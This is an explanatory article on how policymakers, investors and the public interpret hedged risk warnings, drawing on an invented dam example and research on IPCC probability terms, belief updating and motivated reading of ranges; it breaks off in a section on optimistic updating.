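# How policymakers, investors and publics take up hedged warnings of danger

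## What is a hedged risk warning, and what can happen to it?

A hedged warning states a possible harm along with a probability, a condition, a time span or a level of confidence. Climate scientists, epidemiologists, nuclear engineers and intelligence analysts routinely issue such warnings, and researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) now issue them about their own field. A warning's uptake is what its audience comes to believe, repeat or do after hearing it. Uptake often differs from what the speaker intended. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference comes from error and how much comes from people sensibly weighing the warning against other things they know.

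### The parts of a warning

Take an invented case. Engineers have inspected a dam above a town, and they write to the town council:

> If the owner leaves the spillway as it is, the dam has about a 10% chance of failing within 20 years and flooding the lower town. We have low confidence in this figure, which rests on one inspection and the record of 40 similar dams.

The harm is the flood. In a definition that risk analysts still use, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated risk as a "set of triplets", each made up of something that can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. The engineers' letter contains one triplet. A fuller assessment would list others, such as a slow leak that ruins some farmland. The harm also needs a definition sharp enough that people can later tell whether it happened. Rain forecasts show what goes wrong otherwise.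 According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, people have a feeling for what 70% means, but many are unsure whether it refers to 70% of the day, 70% of the area, or the chance of measurable rain at the weather station. (In the United States it is the last.)

A warning's probability means little without its time span. If the danger is the same every year, a 10% chance over 20 years is about half a percent a year. A reader who misses the "20 years" and takes 10% as the yearly chance is implicitly assuming an 88% chance over 20 years.

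The warning is also conditional. The engineers give the chance of failure if the owner does nothing, but not the chance that the owner will do nothing. If there is an even chance of a rebuild, and a rebuild removes the danger, the overall chance of a flood is 5%, and the engineers' 10% is still correct. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell the scientists who assess climate research for governments to judge such findings in two steps, first how certain the cause is and then how certain the effect is given the cause. Scientists can be very certain that a cause would produce an effect even when they are hardly certain of the cause itself.

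Confidence is the part of the warning that readers most easily confuse with the risk itself. The 10% describes the dam, while "low confidence" describes how much the engineers know about it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, call these direct and indirect uncertainty. Their example is a criminal trial, where the direct uncertainty is about whether the accused is guilty and the indirect uncertainty is about how good the evidence is, for instance whether the forensic expert is competent and had suitable data. Institutions also have trouble conveying the distinction. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because it judges the evidence of a link equally strong for both. Many people wrongly took this to mean that bacon is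 as dangerous as smoking.

Still, probability and confidence are not fully independent. The National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college for intelligence staff, illustrates this with two invented forecasts. An analyst can sensibly write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and that her confidence is moderate. It would make no sense for her to write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade but that her confidence is low, because poor evidence cannot support near-certainty. A 10% estimate with low confidence is coherent, because another inspection might move it to 2% or 30%. Senior officials who read intelligence assessments asked what was meant when both measures appeared in one sentence. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US agencies, now forbids stating both in the same sentence, but the university's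 researchers found that the confusion continued after the rule was introduced.

The last part of the warning is its grounds, here one inspection and 40 similar dams. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask for a "traceable account" of the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and of how far experts agree. An outsider can use the grounds to check the estimate and to see when two alarming letters rest on the same inspection.

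Real warnings seldom have all six parts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports two that circulated in the same week. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. His warning includes a harm, a probability and a time span, but no condition. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) "without more robust alignment", he expects a permanent loss of control, and that most people could then die. He gives a condition but no date or probability. Readers can't tell from these two statements which man is more worried.

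### Truncation, amplification and discounting

Truncation is repeating a warning without one or more of its qualifications. "Dam has 10% chance of failing, engineers say" leaves out the condition, the time span and the engineers' confidence in the figure. "Engineers: dam could flood town" also leaves out the number. Some cuts do no harm; a resident deciding whether to come to a meeting doesn't need to know about the 40 similar dams. Cuts can make a danger look smaller as well as bigger, as when a councillor tells the meeting only the part of the letter that says the engineers have low confidence in their figure.

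Amplification is taking the danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the source said. (Risk researchers also use "social amplification" for a broader process in which media and institutions make a danger seem larger or smaller.) It can happen even when every word of the warning is intact. A resident may read the whole letter and come away thinking that the dam will probably fail in the next few winters. Something similar may have happened in October 2005, when researchers asked two groups of experts how likely the bird flu virus H5N1 was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Public health experts mostly answered around 10%. Technology experts, who were there to advise on keeping society running in a pandemic, gave higher figures. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that the technology experts saw how worried the health experts were and inferred a high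 probability from the worry. They may instead have listened to both camps of health experts and sided with the more worried one, an explanation the article also allows for. The survey answers fit both explanations, so they don't show whether the technology experts misread their colleagues or took a side in a real dispute.

Discounting a warning means giving it less weight than its source intended, in belief or in action. One resident reads the letter, thinks engineers always write this sort of thing, and puts the chance at 1%. Her neighbour accepts the 10% figure but does nothing about it. Both have discounted the warning, though nothing so far suggests that either is foolish.

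### What each audience needs

Policymakers must choose an action and answer for it afterwards. The condition in the dam letter matters most to the council because the council can change the spillway. The exact probability may matter less than one would expect. If a new spillway costs $30 million and a flood would cost $1 billion, then on the simplest calculation the rebuild pays for itself at any probability above 3%. The council therefore doesn't need to settle whether the probability is 8% or 15%, though it would need to settle whether it is 2% or 4%. Policymakers also need to know what would change the estimate, so ODNI tells analysts to name, where appropriate, the signs that would alter their judgment.

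Investors price a town bond that matures in two years by the chance of failure in that time, roughly 1%, and by who would pay for the damage. If the national government has promised to cover it, the bond's price may hardly change on the day the letter comes out, even though people may drown and every bondholder believes the engineers.

Members of the public have to decide what to worry about, what to support and what to do. Most residents cannot rebuild a dam's spillway, but they can vote for a levy, buy insurance, move uphill or focus on other problems. They usually hear the warning last and in its shortest form, and they are less able than a minister to ask the engineers what "low confidence" means.

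### Prior belief and updating

A prior belief is how likely someone thought something was before getting new information. Updating is changing that belief in response to the information. How far someone should update on a warning depends on how much more likely the warning would be if the danger were real than if it were not.

Suppose that engineers send alarming letters about 80% of unsound dams and, out of caution, about 20% of sound ones. Ana thinks that 200 in every 1,000 dams are unsound. She would expect letters about 160 of those 200, and about 160 of the 800 sound ones. Half of the dams with letters would therefore be unsound, so a letter should raise her belief that a dam is unsound from 20% to 50%. Ben thinks that only 20 in 1,000 are unsound. He would expect letters about 16 of those, and about 196 of the 980 sound ones, so the same letter should raise his belief from 2% to about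 7.5%. Although both trust the letter equally and calculate correctly, the gap between their beliefs grows from 18 to about 42 percentage points.

Ana and Ben moved in the same direction, but Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that two people can reasonably move in opposite directions. Two spectators, Alice and Bob, glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith has white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith has black, so he concludes that Jones is. They disagree because they make different background assumptions about how the evidence came about. Jern and colleagues also prove that if two people agree on how the evidence bears on the question, they cannot rationally move in opposite directions, however different their starting points.

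The background assumption people bring to a warning is often about its source. A resident who believes the engineers write the same letter about every dam, because their firm sells spillways, learns nothing from the letter and should not change her estimate of the danger. Stronger distrust can make people believe a claim less after hearing it. *Rational Irrationality* (2016), which fitted a model of this kind to people's beliefs about climate change, found that a small number of US conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists moved away from the scientific consensus when they learned of it.

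This way of reasoning can excuse too much. The arithmetic checks only how Ben updated from his initial 2%, which might itself be baseless. The philosopher Kevin Dorst also points out, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, that people's opinions often shift in predictable directions. The standard theory does not allow this, because a rational person who expected to be more convinced of something next year would have reason to be more convinced already. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that even predictable shifts can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it is unclear. Warnings with low confidence and thin grounds seem likely to be ambiguous in this way.

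### When uptake counts as distorted

Uptake of a warning is distorted only if it departs from what the source said or from what the evidence warrants. If engineers say that a dam might fail, anyone who reports that they expect it to fail has misreported them, whatever the state of the dam. This first kind of departure is fairly easy to check by comparing the retelling with the original. ODNI applies a similar standard to its analysts as senders, who should ensure that the customer receives the message they meant to send.

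The second half concerns what people go on to believe and do, and it is much harder to apply. A geologist who knows the valley may repeat the letter faithfully and still put the chance at 2%, because she has evidence that the engineers lack. A landlord may also say 2% because he could not bear to lose his houses, and only his estimate is a distortion. The two answers would look the same in a survey that recorded nothing else, so researchers studying discounting have to find out what people believed beforehand and what they think of the source.

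Low concern alone does not show distortion. A tenant who leaves town within the year faces a risk of about half a percent and may reasonably be unconcerned by the letter. High concern about a small probability does not show amplification either. The H5N1 experts expected the virus to kill about 15% of those it infected, and Issues in Science and Technology remarks that a 10% chance of such a virus spreading is plenty to worry about.

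The outcome doesn't settle whether the warning was right, either. If the dam is still standing in 20 years, that won't prove the engineers wrong, because they gave it a 90% chance of standing even with the old spillway. A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Judging a forecaster takes a long record of forecasts. Weather services have one, and it rains about 70% of the time when they announce a 70% chance of rain, but nobody has such a record for pandemics or human extinction.

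### What different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments isolate a cause. Earlier studies had found that Americans who score higher on tests of reasoning are more divided by party over climate change, and many researchers concluded that people use their reasoning to defend their side. But good reasoners also differ from others in what they already know and believe. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, therefore randomly assigned people to judge arguments about global warming either at leisure or in 28 seconds each while holding a pattern of dots in memory. Those who had more opportunity to think judged the arguments more in line with their prior beliefs about the climate. Once the researchers took those beliefs into account, extra thinking did not widen the gap between the parties. Random assignment makes it credible that the extra thinking itself led people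 to rely more on their prior beliefs, but it does not show whether doing so was reasonable or self-serving. Bago and colleagues say their result fits both. Experimental tasks are also clearer than situations in ordinary life, and the answers have few consequences, which can make people's judgment look better or worse than it is.

Market data show what people do with money at stake, which is a good check on what they say. But a price reflects many beliefs at once. If the price of the town's bonds does not change after the letter, investors may have dismissed it, known about the spillway for years, or expected the government to pay.

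Case histories show the order of events in real decisions, but rarely their causes. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The official Butler Review later found no deliberate distortion, but concluded that the dossier had not made the intelligence committee's warnings about the limits of its evidence sufficiently clear. Britain joined the invasion in 2003, and investigators then found no active weapons of mass destruction. Van der Bles and colleagues write that the loss of the caveats had a dramatic effect on public and official opinion. The documents leave little doubt that the caveats were lost, but the effect is harder to establish, because we can't observe what would have happened had they been kept and because, according to the review, the government had wanted a document to help it argue for a policy it already held.

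## How do people turn probability words and numbers into beliefs?

Most institutions that issue warnings prefer words such as "likely" or "very unlikely", which psychologists call verbal probabilities, and leave each reader to supply a number. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, attribute this preference to words feeling more natural and to a worry that numbers look more precise than the evidence is. Reviews of this research, according to van der Bles and colleagues, suggest that a person usually means the same thing by "likely" each time, but that readers differ, so one may take it to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%.

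### A table of agreed meanings

Some institutions publish a table that ties each word to a range of numbers. The best-known one belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. Mastrandrea and colleagues set it out for the IPCC's authors as follows:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
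| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The ranges in the table overlap. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "very likely" and "likely", and "likely" rules out only chances below about 66%. In ordinary conversation, calling something "likely" usually implies that it is not almost certain, so the table itself departs from everyday usage. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) removed this overlap when it adapted the scale, and its "likely" stops at 90%, as the comparison of scales in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows.

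Different organizations attach different numbers to the same probability words. Ho and colleagues found that "unlikely" meant 20–45% to the US National Intelligence Council and 15–20% to Britain's Defence Intelligence. An analyst who relied on one country's definitions would misread "unlikely" in the other country's reports.

### How far readings drift toward 50%

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them slightly reworded. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the report's authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values that seemed consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the words. A second could click to open the IPCC's table of the numerical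 range for each probability word. A third saw the IPCC's range beside the word in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

| Term | IPCC's range | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

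People took the stated likelihood as closer to 50% than intended, a pattern called regressive reading. Without numbers, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers read "very likely" as less than 70%. Being able to consult the table helped only a little. Of those who could, 6% gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%.

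Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better, but 41% of estimates still fell outside the IPCC's ranges, down from 53%. Readers who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges.

According to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), Budescu's team found the same pattern outside Illinois in 2012, in a nationally representative sample of Americans. People's politics and views on climate affected how they read the words, but printing the numbers helped regardless of those views. The magazine also reports average readings from the team's research of 62% for "very likely", well below the Illinois median, and 41% for "very unlikely", above the Illinois median.

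*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the design of the largest study, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. The study randomly assigned people to see the sentences with either the IPCC's table or a numerical range beside each term. In every sample, people's estimates leaned toward 50%. Printing the ranges brought estimates closer to the IPCC's meaning, helped people tell the terms apart, and made interpretations more similar across languages. Even so, for every term, in both formats, fewer than half of the estimates fell inside the IPCC's range. Translation can also add errors. For example, the Chinese version of the 2007 report rendered "unlikely" with a word that literally means "impossible".

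Some of this comes from averaging, not widespread misunderstanding. The range for "very unlikely" starts at zero, so careless or confused answers that fall outside it can only be too high, and a few of them can raise the average. If four readers in five take the phrase to mean 5% and the fifth is confused and answers 50%, the average is 14%, even though most readers understood the phrase. But this can't easily explain an average of 41%, because with the same answers, four readers in five would have to be confused.

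The wording of the sentences may have confused people. In the Illinois experiment, half of the sentences containing "unlikely" or "very unlikely" were double negatives, such as "it is very unlikely that heat waves will not continue to become more frequent". Someone who answers 5% to the other two "very unlikely" sentences but misreads this one and answers 90% averages 33%, the median in the table. But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term, so double negatives are probably not the main cause.

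Confusion about vocabulary can't fully explain these answers either. The median reader put "very unlikely" at 17% while looking at sentences that gave the chance as under 10%. Those readers had been told what the phrase meant, so they may have read too quickly, or given their own view of the climate when asked for the authors' view.

Readers also misread the IPCC's terms partly because its ranges differ from ordinary usage. Ho and colleagues asked more than 300 Americans what the four terms meant outside any sentence, and drew the boundaries where one term began to fit better than the next. "Very likely" then started at 65% or 75%, depending on the method. They tested these boundaries on British and Australian readers who had access to the IPCC's table. About a quarter of those readers' estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges, while 40 to 50% fell within the ranges drawn from ordinary usage.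 A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 80% is following ordinary usage, even though 80% is below the IPCC's range. For "very unlikely", though, ordinary usage ran from 0 to 15%, close to the IPCC's own range. The very high readings of that phrase seem to come mostly from the sentences around it.

### When the outcome is a disaster

People read a higher probability into the same word when the outcome is worse, which is called the severity effect. Demonstrating it takes some care because severe outcomes also tend to be rarer, and people read a word as a lower probability when the event is rare. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists three studies, the first by Weber and Hilton in 1990, that found the effect after accounting for differences in frequency. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn IPCC authors that their readers may also interpret probability words this way.

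There are two plausible reasons why people read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is more serious. A patient may suppose that a doctor who calls a tumour "possible" is softening bad news, which the doctor would have no need to do with a cold. That would be a sensible inference about the speaker. Alternatively, people may overestimate the probability because being unprepared for a disaster is worse than worrying needlessly. This caution may be wise, but it confuses how bad an outcome is with how probable it is.

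For a rare catastrophe, regressive reading and the severity effect both raise readers' estimates of the risk. Suppose the engineers put the chance of a dam failure at 5% and called it "very unlikely". Regression would move readers' estimates up toward the middle, perhaps to 20 or 30%, and would do the same for a 5% chance of a burst garden pipe. The severity effect would raise the estimate for the dam more than the one for the pipe. When a catastrophe is probable, the two effects work against each other. If the engineers call the failure "very likely", regression lowers readers' estimates from 95% while severity raises them.

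The rarity of dam failures works against both influences, because people take the same probability word to mean a lower number when the event is rare. It is hard to say which influence is strongest in an extreme case, since the Budescu studies tested nothing rarer than "very unlikely". But if either of the first two dominates, people who dismiss warnings of rare catastrophes do so for some reason other than reading the words as too small a number.

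Words convey very small probabilities poorly. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 1%, so it doesn't distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in a million. When psychologists tested the phrase on people in a London park, they overheard one woman choosing a high number because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

Experts who use the words also disagree about what they mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), a study in Scotland, reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less when the subject was avalanches. The lowest estimate was 8 slopes in 100. Some forecasters may regard even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche as high, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether to ski the slope. A skier who assumes that "likely" means 70% would then, without being careless, read the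 warning as stronger than the forecaster meant it.

### What "unlikely" suggests besides a number

Two phrases can express the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes. "There is a small chance of a flood" makes people think about the flood, while "a flood is unlikely" makes them think about it not happening. The IPCC recommends negative phrases like "unlikely" for low probabilities. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people that tested whether such phrases also make a forecast seem less well founded.

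In one of them, 481 UK residents judged statements containing either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". When asked for a number, they gave similar ones, 24% for the first phrase and 19% for the second. Their other answers differed a great deal:

| Response | "It is unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
|---|---|---|
| Explained the statement with a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
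| Thought a scientist using the phrase disagreed with colleagues | 48% | 22% |
| Completed a sea-level forecast with a value outside the models' range | 60% | 11% |

The oddest result in the table is in the last row, where people saw a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise and then chose an amount that fitted a phrase. Most of those given "unlikely" chose an amount that no model had projected. People who passed a comprehension test on the graph chose such values just as often as those who failed, so they weren't misreading it. They apparently took "unlikely" to mean something beyond what the evidence supports.

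Another experiment put the phrases into newspaper headlines and asked 414 people how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree. For a forecast of rising temperatures in Australia, "a small possibility" led to estimates 1.17 standard deviations higher than "unlikely" did, a very large effect for a change of wording. It also made the evidence seem more solid, by 0.77 standard deviations. For a forecast of falling rainfall in Africa, the effect on estimates of agreement was only 0.21 standard deviations, and the effect on how solid the evidence seemed was too small to distinguish from chance.

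The team then attributed four forecasts of 3°C of warming to the IPCC and showed each of 802 people one of them. People guessed that 42 scientists in 100 would agree that such warming was "unlikely", 59 that there was "a small probability" of it, and 62 that it had a "10–33% probability". Saying instead that warming would "likely" not reach 3°C did not raise perceived agreement, as people guessed 40. People thus perceived about as much agreement with the numerical range as with the positive phrase, "a small probability". The wording made no reliable difference to how concerned people were.

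Perceived disagreement may not be a misreading, however. Many people expect a lot of warming, so when a scientist calls 3°C unlikely, they may think he is playing down the danger and reasonably guess that his colleagues would object. A further experiment with 873 people fits this explanation. When temperature forecasts assumed low emissions, and so gave an amount of warming that people already expected to be exceeded, "unlikely" lowered perceived agreement. When the forecasts assumed high emissions, the wording had no significant effect on perceived agreement. "Unlikely" also reduced concern in this experiment but not in the previous one, so its effect on concern remains unsettled.

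Juanchich and colleagues recommend writing "a low probability of severe drought" rather than "a high probability that severe drought will not occur". Small changes in grammar matter. In their first experiment, "the likelihood is low" led 86% of people to give reasons against the event, nearly as many as "unlikely", while "there is a small probability" led only 43% to do so. The researchers would reserve "unlikely" for claims that should be set aside, such as the claim that current climate change is natural.

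They also cite an earlier computer-game experiment in which players who read that a landslide was "unlikely" evacuated less often than players who read that it had "a small probability". This may explain how the same public can both overestimate small probabilities and ignore them. Someone asked for a number may put "unlikely" at 20% and still act as though the engineers had ruled the event out, which studies that collect only numbers would miss.

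### Taking confidence for likelihood

Besides likelihood, the IPCC grades its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors that a confidence level is not a probability, but the previous guidance, from 2005, defined confidence levels with numbers. The likelihood and confidence scales still appear in the same reports. Authors usually attach one or the other to a finding, and a likelihood term with no stated confidence is supposed to imply high confidence. A reader who sees "likely" in one sentence and "medium confidence" in the next could easily take them for points on the same scale.

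Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, cite interviews in which some IPCC authors also treated the confidence and likelihood scales as interchangeable, while others treated confidence as a judgment about the quality of the likelihood estimate. *Confident, likely, or both?* points out that the IPCC had left its framework unchanged since 2010, despite criticism that the distinctions were unclear.

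Kause and colleagues surveyed contributors to the IPCC's sixth round of reports and asked them to turn combinations such as "very unlikely, high confidence" into numerical ranges. The experts gave wider ranges with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence", and their ranges only partly matched the IPCC's table, in which "very unlikely" means 0–10% whatever the confidence. Widening the range still seems sensible, because someone who trusts the evidence less should be less sure that the true figure is under 10%.

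Mistaking "low confidence" for "low probability" is harmful. It would be especially unfortunate with IPCC findings, because IPCC guidance tells authors to report low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Someone who has understood a warning still has to adjust their beliefs by the right amount. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people adjust too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Earlier experiments had mostly found that people adjust too little, but those experiments had rarely used weak evidence.

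In the simplest part of the researchers' own experiment, 500 people started with two equally likely possibilities, then saw a signal, of one of 16 strengths, pointing to one of them. A signal that is right 60% of the time should move a person's belief from 50% to 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time should move it to 90%. People moved too far when signals were right less than 60% of the time and not far enough when they were right more than two-thirds of the time. The estimated point where overreaction gave way to underreaction was 64%.

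The explanation Augenblick and colleagues offer is that people perceive the strength of evidence only roughly, and so lean toward a middling strength. Their formula fits this with two numbers:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (actual strength)^0.76

A signal's strength here is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the signal is if the claim is true than if the claim is false.

The engineers' letter should have raised Ana's estimate of the probability that the dam was unsound from 20% to 50%. Engineers were four times as likely to write such a letter about an unsound dam as about a sound one, so the letter's strength is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The formula reduces this to 1.13, which means that Ana treats the letter as though engineers were only 3.1 times as likely to write it about an unsound dam as about a sound one. Her estimate therefore rises only to 44%.

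Suppose instead that she never gets the letter but hears a neighbour mention a damp patch below the dam, and that such remarks are 1.1 times as common near unsound dams as near sound ones. The strength of this evidence is 0.095, but she perceives it as 0.147, so her estimate rises to 22.5% instead of 21.6%. That difference is negligible. But if ten neighbours independently mention damp patches over a summer and she updates each time, she ends up at 52%, when the evidence supports 39%. The ten remarks together are weaker evidence than the engineers' letter, yet they move her further than the letter would have.

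This calculation assumes she takes in the remarks one at a time. Augenblick and colleagues also found that people who receive several signals pay too little attention to how many there are, which would narrow the gap.

Further results support the idea that imprecise perception contributes to these errors. People who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking made larger errors in both directions, and errors shrank with experience of the task. Betting and financial markets show a similar pattern. Across more than 5 million sports-betting transactions and 4 million daily option prices, the probabilities implied by prices generally moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was only weak evidence about it, and too little near the end. This evidence is less direct, because it uses time to the outcome as a proxy for the strength of the news, and because option prices also reflect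 how much investors dislike risk.

If the account carries over to warnings, people will adjust their beliefs somewhat too much after a thinly supported alarm and too little after a thorough scientific assessment, even when they understand and trust both. However, participants in the main experiment had a good idea of how reliable each signal was. Residents below a dam have to judge a warning's reliability themselves, and their judgment will depend on what they already think of the engineers.

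## Do people take the part of an uncertain warning that suits them?

Suppose that after a second inspection, the engineers change their estimate of the dam's chance of failing within 20 years from 10% to a range of 2% to 30%. A landlord in the lower town can repeat the 2% and a campaigner for a new spillway can repeat the 30%, and both figures come from the engineers. The worry is that any range or hedge lets people choose whichever end suits them. If so, people with opposing views should interpret the same range differently, and they should differ less when the warning leaves less room for interpretation.

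### Filling in a range

A bare range doesn't show which values inside it are most likely. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, found that people vary a good deal in what they assume. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, some people treat every value as equally likely, roughly the same number think the middle values are more likely, and a few think the two extremes are most likely.

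These assumptions can make a large difference. Three readers could all accept a forecast of 1 to 8 degrees of warming and still disagree about the chance of more than 6 degrees. A reader who thinks 1 degree is most likely, with the chances falling steadily to nothing at 8, would put it at about 8%. One who treats all the values as equally likely would put it at 29%. One who thinks 8 degrees is most likely, with the chances falling steadily to nothing at 1, would put it at 49%.

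*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's worldviews shape which values in a range they assume are likeliest. As van der Bles and colleagues describe the results, people who more strongly accepted climate change tended to think the middle or high values of a warming range were likeliest. Those who accepted it less tended to treat the values as equally likely or to favour the low ones. The difference remained after Dieckmann's team accounted for numerical skill and reasoning ability. It shrank when they used a graph to make the correct interpretation clear, and EFSA reports that it disappeared in one instance.

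This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, but part of it fits badly. Treating all values in the range as equally likely doesn't suit a doubter, because it makes high warming seem more likely. In the example above, a reader who does this gives warming above 6 degrees a 29% chance, while one who thinks the middle values are most likely gives it about 16%. Doubters who read the range this way may simply have assumed less about it.

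It is also unclear what question people thought they were answering. EFSA's reviewers found only one study in this field that explicitly asked participants what the forecast said; most asked for people's own interpretation or response. A doubter who favours the low end of an unexplained range may be combining the forecast with other reasons she has to expect little warming. In that case, a graph would shrink the difference because it gives her information she previously had to guess.

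A study by Kuhn, which EFSA also reviews, compared warnings that treated uncertainty differently. People's environmental attitudes predicted how large they thought a risk was even when the warning didn't mention uncertainty, and also when it presented the two ends of a range as the conclusions of sources with opposite biases. Attitudes were a weaker predictor when the warning gave a best estimate with a range around it.

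In *Communications about uncertainty in scientific climate-related findings* (2021), Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reviewed 51 articles and recommended something similar, such as giving a best estimate of 4 degrees with a range of 1 to 8. But they found only one study that tested such combinations, and only 8% of the studies they reviewed used nationally representative samples.

Some people choose the end of a range that they would presumably like least. Johnson and Slovic told Americans that a chemical in drinking water posed a 1 in a million risk of cancer, and that the real figure might be anywhere from zero to 10 in a million. About half thought the highest figure was correct, van der Bles and colleagues report. Distrust may explain this, since people who suspect that experts play down risks have a reason to believe the highest figure the experts give. *Effects of communicating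 uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* reports that Johnson later found people often attributed such ranges to experts' self-interest or incompetence.

Words leave more room for interpretation than numbers. In the national survey by Budescu's team, ideology and climate views affected how people read the IPCC's likelihood terms. If people took the question to be about what the IPCC meant, at least one side was misreading the report, whoever was right about the climate. Printing the numbers helped people whatever their views. It would bring both sides closer to the IPCC's meaning, but would not necessarily close the gap between them.

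### Good and bad news about warming

People might also be selective about which warnings they believe. Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues (2016) tested this with revised forecasts in *How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*. According to Sunstein (2018), in *How do People Really Think about Climate Change*, the team recruited 302 people in the United States online. It divided them into strong, moderate and weak believers in man-made climate change by asking whether they thought it was occurring, whether they supported the Paris climate agreement and whether they considered themselves environmentalists.

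Participants first read that many scientists expected warming of up to 6°F, and gave their own estimates. The researchers then asked some of them, chosen at random, to assume that prominent scientists had found the situation far better than previously thought and now expected 1 to 5 degrees. The others were asked to assume that it was far worse, with 7 to 11 degrees likely. Everyone then gave a new estimate. The researchers also ran a version without the initial 6-degree figure. The table shows the average changes in participants' estimates, in °F.

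| Belief in man-made climate change | Good news | Bad news | Good news, no initial figure | Bad news, no initial figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −0.9 | almost +2 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Moderate | about −1.5 | about +1.5 | −1.6 | +1.8 |
| Weak | about −1 | about 0 | −1.85 | +1.4 |

Strong believers changed their estimates more after bad news, while weak believers changed theirs more after good news. If the changes add up, hearing one forecast of each kind would move the two groups' estimates about 2 degrees further apart in the first version and about 1.35 degrees in the second. Sunstein and colleagues therefore think a stream of mixed evidence may polarize people.

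The most striking result, that weak believers ignored bad news, was not repeated in the team's own rerun, where these people raised their estimates by 1.4 degrees. They weren't necessarily sceptics. Sunstein and colleagues described them in the 2016 draft as people who "doubt" that man-made climate change is occurring, but in a later abstract as people who "are not sure". Since each person saw only one revised forecast, lying entirely above or below 6 degrees, the experiment measured how far people believed a forecast, not whether they chose the convenient end of one.

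In *How people update their beliefs about climate change*, Kube, Wullenkord and colleagues (2023) criticize Sunstein's team for relying on a single belief and a made-up forecast. In their own two experiments, 278 and 306 people estimated a series of climate risks, such as how much longer droughts in Germany would last with 3°C of warming, then saw current scientific projections and estimated again. Kube and colleagues had predicted that people would respond more to good news. In the first experiment people responded somewhat more to bad news, and in the second there was no reliable difference.

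People with weaker environmental attitudes leaned toward good news in both experiments, the same direction as Sunstein's result. But the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.18, so attitudes accounted for about 2 to 3% of the variation in how people leaned. The researchers recruited through email lists, public postings and social media, and got mostly young, well-educated women. Such a sample probably contains few committed doubters, so it may understate the effect.

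### Is good news easier to believe?

Sunstein's experiment grew out of research on how people judge risks in their own lives. In the usual task, people estimate their chance of something bad, such as getting cancer, then learn the average for people like them and estimate again. Many studies find that people change their estimates more when the average risk is lower than they guessed than when it is higher.

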